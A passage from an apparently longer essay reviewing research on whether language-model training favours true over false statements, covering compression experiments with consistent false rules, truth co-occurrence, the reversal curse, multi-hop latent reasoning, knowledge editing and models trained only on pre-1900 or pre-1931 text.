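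A bigger change is that many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched this reasoning on and off in the same models and found that it helped even with simple factual questions that need no deduction. Some of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Much of the rest came from recalling related facts. But when a model invented some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be false.

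Recalling a related fact can help a model retrieve another without being evidence for it, so these gains may not come from self-completion. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of the tested Wikipedia facts without reasoning, although they had stored nearly all of them. Across all the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning less often produced facts that a model had apparently not stored. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen facts that are hard to guess, so models had little opportunity to infer them.

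Language models are still weak at staying consistent between separate conversations. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of related share price movements, with each question in a new session. In one especially bad case, the answers were 40% and 38.3% for two mutually exclusive outcomes, but 81.7% for the chance that either would happen. The models were less coherent when the events had richer logical connections, which is where using those connections would help a reasoner most.

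Developers can train for this kind of consistency directly. Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate the flips of 100 biased coins, but told it the actual bias of only half of them. For 40 of the other coins, the biases it reported had an R² of −0.40 against the true values, which is worse than giving the average bias for every coin. The researchers then rewarded the model for reporting biases that matched its own simulated flips, and the R² rose to 0.60. This worked because the model had learned to simulate the coins from accurate samples. If the samples had been wrong, the same reward would have taught it to report the wrong biases.

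## Whether learning to predict text favours truth

The training penalty is lowest when a model matches the proportions of right and wrong answers in its training text, so the penalty does not by itself favour truth. A preference for truth could still come from the model's limited capacity, if truths take less capacity to store than errors. It could also come from the way writers distribute truths and falsehoods across texts, if one true statement is a sign that others will follow. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on small models whose training text they generated themselves.

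### Prediction as compression

Researchers usually discuss the role of capacity in terms of compression. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because a code can use fewer bits for tokens to which the predictor gives a higher probability. A token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so one with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The penalty that training reduces is the same quantity in a different unit.

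Anyone who wants to decompress the text also needs the predictor, and a predictor that simply contained the whole text would save nothing. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed in 1978, takes this into account. It recommends the model M of the data D with the smallest total

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and L(D | M) the number it takes to describe the data with the model's help. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* analyses the training of language models as a two-part code of this kind.

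Suppose a text contains 10,000 multiplication problems. A description of how to multiply takes up a fixed amount of space and then accounts for every correct answer. If 5,000 of the answers are wrong, and each contains one of 16 equally likely slips, it takes 4 bits to record each slip, or 20,000 bits in total. Another 5,000 slips would cost as much again. But if all 5,000 wrong answers come from one mistaken rule, such as multiplying by a number that is one too small, the description needs to contain that rule only once. (In both cases it takes some further bits to record which answers are wrong.)

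A language model has to save space in a similar way. According to Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, models that take up gigabytes learn from tens of terabytes of text. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* argues that they retain only the information relevant to their training objective. One would expect a model under this pressure to keep the multiplication rule and lose most of the individual slips, but there is no similar reason for it to lose a mistaken rule. This reasoning assumes an ideal learner, though, and the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters does not search for the shortest description, so the question needs experiments.

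### Random errors and a consistent false rule

*Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports more than 500 training runs with models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. For "Expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x", the correct solution ends with 2x + 15.

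In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors, so this one might end with 2x + 11. In another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. For example, multiplying only the first term in a bracket gives 2x + 5 here and produces the same error in every similar problem.

An obvious way to test for a preference for truth is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on this pairwise comparison, which suggests a strong preference for truth when errors are random. At 86 million parameters, the model assigned the correct solution a higher probability in 87.4% of the comparisons.

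Most of that figure comes from how the measure works. Suppose a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 50%, matching its share of the text, and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 5%, so the correct one scores higher in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable. If there were only one wrong answer, it would get the whole 50% and the two would tie.

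Pairwise scores therefore rise with the number of different errors, whether or not the model favours the truth. Krestnikov shows this with models of 3.5 million parameters. Raising the number of false rules in the text from two to ten increased the correct solution's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 79.1% to 90.1%, but reduced its share of the probability from 47.8% to 38.7%.

The current version of the paper uses this share as its main measure. For each problem, Krestnikov lists every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced and calculates

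share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

A model that reproduces the frequencies in the text scores 50%, however many wrong solutions there are.

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% when the errors were random, but the correct solution had no advantage when the errors followed one false rule. The results were almost the same for a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. There the share was 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a false rule.

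The nine-point lead is modest, and the training penalty does not explain it, because the best prediction would have been 50%. One would expect such a lead if the model lacked the capacity to reproduce all the errors and kept the correct method instead.

But part of the lead could be an artefact, because the share leaves out wrong solutions that the generator could not have produced. A model that gave 50% to the correct solution, 35% to the listed errors and 15% to other wrong answers would score 50/85, or 59%, without favouring the truth. Krestnikov points out that the measure covers only the listed solutions, and has not ruled out a bias in models trained on contradictory text.

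In the main experiment, models with fewer than 86 million parameters scored below 50%, and the smallest scored only 18.6%. These models were also bad at mathematics, so their low scores don't show that they favoured falsehood. Even when trained only on correct solutions, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored just 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for one with 86 million.

### Errors that a model can learn to predict

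A further experiment tested larger models on problems that were not in the training text. Each wrong answer was the correct answer plus an offset. In some versions of the text, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed offsets to add, so the errors looked varied but followed a rule that a model could learn. Other versions used rules that were harder to learn. The table gives the correct solution's share of the probability.

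| What determined the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not tested |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not tested |
| The sum of all the numbers, which no model learned to use | 54.8% | 54.6% |

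The last row is the most informative. Its errors followed a strict rule that the models never learned, and the correct solution did about as well as it did against random errors. So an underlying order that the models could not find made no difference.

The 43.4% might mean that the model had moved towards the false system, or just that it was less sure of its arithmetic. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the wrong answer that the rule selected, the correct one had 65.1% of the probability, nearly twice as much as the wrong one. Outside this pair, the probability was on other wrong answers, which fits the second explanation. Krestnikov deleted the models after testing them and cannot tell which explanation is right.

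In these experiments, a true answer gained an advantage when the model could predict it but could not predict the errors. Training rewards predictability, so it favours truth only where errors are unpredictable. Misprints, slips in calculation and misremembered dates mostly are. But a popular misconception is predictable because thousands of people repeat it in much the same words, and so is an obsolete theory with its own textbooks. Ptolemaic astronomy, for example, would have been highly predictable to a model trained on medieval manuscripts.

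Frequency also matters a great deal when the errors are consistent. With models of 3.5 million parameters, Krestnikov varied how many of the solutions followed the false rule. When 60% did, the models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, in 90%. (Pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution.)

Random errors have less effect on a model, even in large numbers. When the text contained four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a 36.1% share, although correct solutions made up only 20% of the text.

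### What remains of the compression account

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper. The first was that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The second was that consistent errors push the correct answer below 50%, a result caused by the false solutions being slightly shorter. The third was that the preference grows steadily as the false system takes longer to describe.

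This last claim was the main quantitative prediction of the compression account. If description length mattered, the correct solution's share should be larger against a false system with 64 stored numbers than against one with four. At 86 million parameters, the share was 51.9% against four stored numbers, 52.6% against 16 and 51.3% against 64, with no trend.

The same experiment produced the one exception to the result about false rules. Against the simplest false system, which had a single stored number, the correct solution had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and a larger share in smaller models. If compression explained the results, a false rule this compact should have done as well as the truth. Krestnikov leaves open which feature of a rule determines the outcome, and now treats compression as an interpretation of the results rather than something the experiments measured.

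It is also unclear how far the results apply to other models and texts. Almost all the results come from artificial mathematics, and the largest models, at 3.08 billion parameters, are small by current standards. In a 413-million-parameter model of an older design, the advantage against random errors nearly disappeared (51.2%).

Krestnikov also replaced names and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the replacements were consistent, the models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of cases, so they did not favour the true version in ordinary prose either. Random replacements could not be evaluated the same way because there are too many possible wrong paragraphs to list.

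*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned an already pre-trained language model with 4 billion parameters on worked solutions that ended in wrong answers, then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached after training on correct solutions. Accuracy should have collapsed if the model had memorised the wrong answers. The model seems to have learned a way of working through problems from the flawed solutions without learning their wrong answers. This fits the idea that unrelated wrong answers are hard to learn, although the experiment did not compare them with wrong answers that follow a rule.

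### Choosing the most probable answer

A model with no preference for truth can still give true answers. If it assigns a 20% probability to the right answer and spreads the other 80% evenly over a hundred wrong ones, the right answer is the most probable one. A system that always outputs its most probable answer will then be right, whereas one that picks answers in proportion to their probabilities will be wrong four times out of five. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, and at one, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

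Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used this effect to explain how a model trained on records of chess games sometimes plays better than every player in them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested it on factual statements. They invented people and places and simulated up to 100 "experts" who wrote about them. In one setting, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature one its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

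The effect is that of a majority vote, and it is much larger than Krestnikov's nine points. It also explains why the pairwise score of 87.4% is useful, even though that score exaggerates the preference for truth. A user who sees only the top answer benefits whenever the correct solution comes first.

A vote of this kind is another way for a model to surpass its sources without relying on truth being systematic. If twenty websites give a stranger's birthday as 9 May and ten others each give a different date, the model can settle on 9 May without knowing anything else about the person. The sources have to make different mistakes, though, and the right answer has to be somewhere in the text.

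Abreu and colleagues add that non-experts often have the same misconceptions, so a vote among them produces the wrong answer. But they found that a model can surpass its sources if people mostly write about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so the correct view of a legal question may be common in the text even if most people are wrong about it.

### True statements near other true statements

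The other idea is the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. According to this hypothesis, true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that describes the moon landing as a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the earth is flat. If the hypothesis is right, it explains why keeping track of truth would help a model to predict text, as Amodei suggested.

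One study looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had happened. About 2.1% of the events had certainly not happened. If these events were spread at random, they would make up both members of 0.044% of pairs of events from the same article. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

This is weak evidence for the hypothesis because the annotations do not identify false statements. For example, an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place also mentions an event that did not happen. Unreliable texts plausibly contain many falsehoods, but the count does not show that they do.

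To see what would follow if the hypothesis were true, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text has four tokens:

*x*  *y*  *x′*  *y′*

Here *x* and *x′* are subjects, such as "the capital city of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and *y* and *y′* are what the text says about them. With probability ρ, both statements are true ("Paris", "British"). Otherwise, the generator replaces both *y* and *y′* with attributes chosen at random. The two statements are unrelated in content, but whether the first is true is a good guide to whether the second will be.

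Suppose ρ is one half and a model has memorised all the right attributes. If it ignores the first statement when predicting the second, it must always give the right attribute a probability of about 50%. Its loss on every true text is then one bit, since −log₂ 0.5 = 1. Its loss on a false text is also one bit higher than necessary, because it has spread only half its probability over the random attributes that might come next. A model that uses the first statement to tell whether the text is true or false avoids this extra bit of loss every time.

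For other values of ρ, the saving per text approaches the binary entropy of ρ as the number of possible attributes grows:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This measures the uncertainty of an event with probability ρ. It is largest when ρ is one half and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% of the texts are true. So keeping track of truth helps a model most when much of what it reads is false. It would not help if everything the model read were true.

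A small network trained on texts that were 99% true learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of training examples, it memorised the right attributes and predicted them whether the first statement was true or false. Its activations began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, it began to give the right attribute a lower probability when the first statement was false. A network trained only on true texts never developed this distinction.

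In the second phase, the network's predictions improved because it became less likely to state the truth in false texts. Training on such data rewards a model for recognising falsehood because this helps it continue the falsehood. A developer could use the same information to make a model more truthful, but the training objective isn't designed to do that.

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested whether earlier falsehoods affect the answers of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They had it complete sentences about which languages people speak, after either two true or two false sentences of the same kind. The false sentences cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 4.5. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but it would also happen if the model were copying the pattern of wrong answers in the prompt.

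Another important limitation of the experiment is that the true attribute of a subject in the artificial language is the one that most often follows it in the training text. If most of the texts had given Lyon as the capital of France, the network would have treated "Lyon" as a sign of a reliable text and "Paris" as a sign of an unreliable one. The same mechanism in a large model would track agreement with the most common claims in its training text. The model could distinguish a conspiracy theorist's writing from an encyclopedia, but it could not detect that the encyclopedia was wrong.

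### Reliable sources and their style

The co-occurrence hypothesis developed from an earlier idea about authors. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested that models group the sources of their training text into "personas", clusters of authors who write and think alike. If reliable sources such as the BBC and *The New York Times* resemble one another, a model can learn what a truthful author would say on many topics, even though no single source covers them all.

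Joshi and colleagues got their main evidence by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions. The proportion of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so the gain did not come from practice at answering questions. Human judges also found an improvement, from 32% to 58%. The researchers warn that superficial patterns in the questions, such as "no" often being the right answer, might account for some of the effect.

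They also trained small models on equations from simulated authors who disagreed about what certain mathematical operators meant. When each author was either right or wrong about nearly everything, the model predicted that an author who had used three operators correctly would use a fourth correctly too. In another version, the training authors were each right about different operators. The model then predicted false answers even for the most truthful new author, because the training author most like this one was wrong about the fourth operator.

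The true and false meanings in these equations were equally easy to compute, so Joshi and colleagues left open whether true answers might be simpler to model in real text, and whether that would help. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that the answer depends on whether the falsehoods are scattered.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports a related effect. After a model was fine-tuned on statements from two sources, only one of which was reliable, it was trained on new statements from both and absorbed more from the source that had been reliable before.

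All these effects depend on recognisable differences between reliable and unreliable sources, and some of those differences may be stylistic. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models track what is true or what merely sounds true. They gave models examples of obviously true claims, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and obviously false ones. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

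During pre-training, the models' performance on this task repeatedly rose and collapsed between one saved version and the next, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable. In a similar test with sums, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 saw examples whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer did not continue the series. After 2.17 trillion tokens of training, it got 81% of such sums right. At 2.19 trillion it got none right, because it continued the series anyway, and at 2.21 trillion it was back at 81.7%.

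Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow patterns compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which the model uses. Larger models are more stable, but they show the same swings on harder tasks. This complicates the compression account, which suggests that a model would keep a good general method once it had learned it.

### Repeated falsehoods in larger models

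Amodei's picture suggests that a model should resist a claim that contradicts much of what it has already learned. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this by further training eight models, of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that repeated false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" 1,000 times each. The models must already have learned a great deal about France and its capital, but after this training they rated the false capital as more likely than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests.

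But the false claim had a much smaller effect on the models' answers to other questions about the same fact. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities, and a fixed procedure used the answers to choose one of eight cities. It chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements. So the models had mostly learned to complete a particular kind of sentence. The falsehood had little effect on the rest of their knowledge, which did not correct it.

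A second experiment used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 summaries and briefings about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected versions and 1 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson.

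When Tian and Rizoiu changed the number in the posts to the correct 24 but kept the misleading wording, models that no longer reproduced the inflated number still produced text saying that people had been arrested for arson.

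## Whether models work out facts missing from their data

Tian and Rizoiu taught their models a false capital, and this had little effect on the models' answers to other kinds of question. That is welcome when the new statement is false, but a model that keeps each new statement apart from everything else it has learned will also fail to work out facts missing from its data.

A model could infer a fact missing from its training data at three points. Suppose the data includes the dates of Charlie Chaplin's birth and death, but not his age when he died. Training could combine the two dates, so that the parameters already favour the answer 88 before anyone asks. The model could instead store only the dates and combine them while answering, in the single pass through the network that produces the next token. Or it could write down both dates and then subtract. When a model answers correctly without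 written steps, an experimenter often can't tell whether the inference happened during training or while answering.

### The reversal curse

The simplest link between two truths is between a statement and its reversal. If Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use this link. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on statements about invented celebrities. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases.

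When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 gave exactly the right name 96.7% of the time and exactly the right description 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.0% on names and 0.1% on descriptions. It also gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the list, so training had no detectable effect on reversed questions. Berglund and colleagues found no improvement when they tried larger and smaller models, added other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, or enlarged the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples.

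This is strong evidence against the idea that training automatically connects truths. The inference needs only one premise and no calculation, and its conclusion is certain. The models had the ability to make it, since they could reverse a statement in the prompt. Learning the link would also have helped them predict text, because people who write "A is B" often write "B is A" somewhere else.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid inference. For example, "a whale is a mammal" does not imply that a mammal is a whale. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions that each fit only one person.

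GPT-4 also showed a gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it knew that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who her son was. This test is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals.

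Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain the failure with a very simple network. Given a person *s* and a relation *r*, the network's score for an answer *y* is

score(*y* | *s*, *r*) = ½ W[*y*, *s*] + ½ W[*y*, *r*]

where W is a table of learned weights. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry W[Bob, Alice]. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on a different entry, W[Alice, Bob]. Ma and colleagues prove that training on husbands alone leaves this entry equal to the entries for all the other wives, so the network can only guess.

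They then add sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Training in this network tends towards a table with a small nuclear norm, which is a measure of a table's size. For a table with two rows and two columns, it equals

√(sum of the squared entries + 2 × |determinant|)

A simplified table for one couple shows why the empty sentences matter. If the table holds a 1 for the forward fact and zeros elsewhere, its norm is 1, and adding a 1 for the reverse fact would raise it to 2. The empty sentences put a 1 in both W[Alice, Alice] and W[Bob, Bob]. The norm is then √5 (about 2.24) without the reverse fact and 2 with it, so training now favours the table that includes the reverse fact.

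In a pre-trained model with a billion parameters, this method raised success on reversed questions from almost zero to as much as 50%, though one form of the added sentences, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", comes close to stating the answer. The logical relation between the two facts was the same throughout, but whether the model used it depended on a detail of the training text unrelated to logic.

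Without such measures, the curse persists. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), models trained in the usual way to predict the next token still scored near 0% on reversed questions. Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, reached 45.0% on such questions about invented celebrities when the researchers hid parts of each sentence and trained it to restore them. But when they never hid the name, the score fell back to 0%. To succeed, the model had to practise producing the name from the description, the same task it was tested on.

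A fact and its reverse were far apart in the model's activations, and a simple classifier could not tell such a pair from a pair of unrelated facts. A fact and its reverse may still be connected in a more complicated way, but the model seems to have stored them separately. Storing both corrects its answers but doesn't give it a general way to infer one truth from another.

### Clues scattered across documents

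*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives the best evidence that models can work out facts missing from their data. In one of its five tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between known cities and a city given only a code name. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without written reasoning or examples in the prompt.

No single distance identifies the city. A city 5,800 km from New York could be anywhere on a large circle. If it is also 9,700 km from Tokyo, it must be at one of the two points where the circles cross, and a distance of 6,500 km from Nairobi rules out one of those. Each distance was in a separate document, so the model was never given them together.

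In other tasks, models given only the results of coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased, and models given only pairs of numbers *x* and *f*(*x*) could define the function and compute its inverse. The method was unreliable, especially with small models and complicated structures. Pres and colleagues, for example, had much less success with their coins before they added a reward for consistency.

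Models probably identify Paris yet fail to reverse a sentence because only identifying Paris makes the training text easier to predict. Once a model treats the code name as another name for Paris, it can predict the remaining distances from what it already knows, so every document pushes its parameters in the same direction. Knowing that Bob's wife is Alice doesn't help a model whose training text only requires it to predict husbands. If this explanation is right, models learn to make the inferences that help them predict the training text and not the others, even when the others are easier.

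The Paris result is also a modest discovery, because the model had already learned about Paris and only had to identify it under another name.

### Several steps in a single pass

The question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires a model to find the director and then the director's year of birth. Researchers call each of these steps a hop.

Invented facts are useful for testing this because a model cannot have read the combined answer anywhere. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two newly learned invented facts without writing out their reasoning. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a familiar one. For instance, a model that has just learned that a real film is an invented person's favourite might be able to name the film's director.

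Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, measured the same ability with real facts from Wikidata, a public database. They first checked that a model could answer each step as a separate question, and then asked the combined question with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of large open models, correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions. With four or more steps, none got above 12%, even though they could answer each step separately.

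The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. The researchers replaced the real names with invented ones, so the models could not rely on memory, and added 16 false trails. All three models correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions. Kimi got 58% of five-step questions and 29% of six-step questions right. So these models can combine facts in a single pass, but do it much less well when they have to retrieve them from their own parameters.

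Part of the explanation may be that a network computes one layer at a time, so it has to identify Steven Spielberg early enough for later layers to look up his year of birth. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the network retrieved the middle fact correctly, but its later layers often didn't use it.

Good performance with facts in the prompt also takes a lot of computation. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters after pre-training on a trillion tokens. In seven short sentences, the test gave three people's birth years, said who else was born in the same year as each of them, and asked for one of the missing years. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Only the largest models of the standard design did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of other text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

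Detkov and colleagues also found a task that much larger models usually fail. They listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour correctly at least 99% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Finding such a point is harder than following a chain of facts because the model must also check that no shorter route exists.

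The strongest closed models have already surpassed these results. With written reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer some newly composed questions that require four or five steps, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, generally managed two or three. How many steps a model can handle without writing them out therefore depends on the model, and is changing quickly.

### Writing the steps out

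Models are much better at working out new facts from text in their prompt than from what they remember from training, so it helps if a model first writes down what it remembers. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found this advantage of prompting over fine-tuning for both reversals and syllogisms. Fine-tuning did help somewhat with syllogisms, perhaps because a model that learns "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" can reach "All X include Z" by association alone.

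Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out what it knew before answering. They tested whether the model would combine facts like "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded, using made-up words in place of real categories. After this training, the model did about as well as one with the entire training text in its prompt.

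The skill carried over to a second set of facts that the model had never practised reasoning about. Chaudhry and colleagues compared this practice with working out the consequences of facts beforehand and adding them to the training text, much as Akyürek and colleagues had done. Adding consequences helped with the facts they were drawn from, but did not measurably help with the second set. Teaching a model to draw inferences when it needs them seems better, because nobody can list in advance all the consequences of what a model knows.

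Reversals remained hard even when the model could write out its reasoning. Asked to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it went through the invented people it could remember, including an architect, a hoverboard racer and a mystery writer, until it found one who matched. It checked each person by recalling the description from the name, the direction it had learned.

This method requires the model to run through a list of candidates. The researchers had trained it to produce random names from a set of 120 so that it could do this. Even so, it usually failed on a single attempt, partly because it misjudged whether a person it recalled fitted the description. A model could use the same method to find which American president was born on a given day, but not to search several billion people for someone born that day.

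### Changing one fact

Researchers can also change a fact in a trained model and see whether its consequences change too. Knowledge editing methods alter a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Suppose an edit makes a model answer that somebody other than Spielberg directed *Jaws*. If asked when the film's director was born, the model should then give the new director's birth year. It should also include *Jaws* in a list of the new director's films, and name the new director when a question uses the film's German title, *Der weiße Hai*. But it should still date the film to 1975 and still list the new director's other films.

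*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named these consequences "ripple effects" and tested several prominent editing methods for them. The methods often failed to produce consistent changes. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models did worst on questions with two steps. In a later study with questions of up to four steps, they did worse as the number of steps increased. Detkov and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who has been elected president and can already name that person's spouse, but cannot answer when asked who the president's spouse is.

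So after an edit, a model behaves more like Abe than like Bob in the steel subsidy example. This limits the damage from a false edit, but also means that a developer who corrects a mistake can't count on the model to correct whatever followed from it. The problem remains, and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) calls it the "two-hop curse".

These experiments are harder on a model than ordinary learning, though, because an edit usually contradicts what the model has read many times and gives no reason for the change. Logic does not determine which other beliefs should then be given up, as Gärdenfors's swan example showed. A model that still associates Spielberg with *Jaws* may be responding sensibly to most of its evidence. *RIPPLECOT* instead puts the new fact in the prompt and has the model reason about it in writing.

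### Models that stop at a past date

If missing truths can be inferred from known ones, a capable model trained on everything written up to some date should be able to work out part of what people discovered later. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes several attempts to test this. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version in February 2026. He suggested training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

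Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, the model had 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens of text, from which Hla removed references to Einstein, relativity and quantum mechanics. He then described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Zhang reports that it mostly failed and imitated the phrasing of old physics texts.

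This is a weak test of what could be worked out from the physics of 1900. The model was tiny by current standards, and some of the evidence came after 1900. Philipp Lenard published the most puzzling fact about the photoelectric effect, that brighter light does not give the electrons more energy, in 1902. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, and a success that depended on this hint would have proved less.

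Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured how many bits per byte it needed to encode nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The number rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. One would expect this, since nobody could have deduced later wars and elections from the newspapers of 1930.

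They also gave their models short Python programs as examples and asked for new ones, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. All the correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting one, the model received a program that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and wrote the decoding program by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It is a small achievement, and the examples in the prompt supplied most of what the model needed.

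Later knowledge is hard to keep out of historical training data. It can get in through prefaces added to later editions, wrong dates in library catalogues, and footnotes that editors wrote long after the original text, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Levine and colleagues filtered their text, but their model could still name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. Zhang reports that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

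*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks in two ways, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One check measures how much probability the model assigns to a description of each event together with its year. The other tests the model with a question about each event, and a correct answer about something after 1913 suggests a leak. Neither check is perfect, since a correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a modern book.

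The measure of surprise can mislead as well. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, compares the surprise *h* of a model M with that of a modern reference model R, for events up to 1820 ("pre") and after 1840 ("post"):

[*h*_M(post) / *h*_R(post)] ÷ [*h*_M(pre) / *h*_R(pre)]

A value above 1 means that M predicts the later events less well, relative to the modern model, as expected if its training text stops in 1840. But a model whose training text included the annals used for the test also scored 1.09. Models trained on old text tend to predict later events less well whether or not their text has a clean cut-off.

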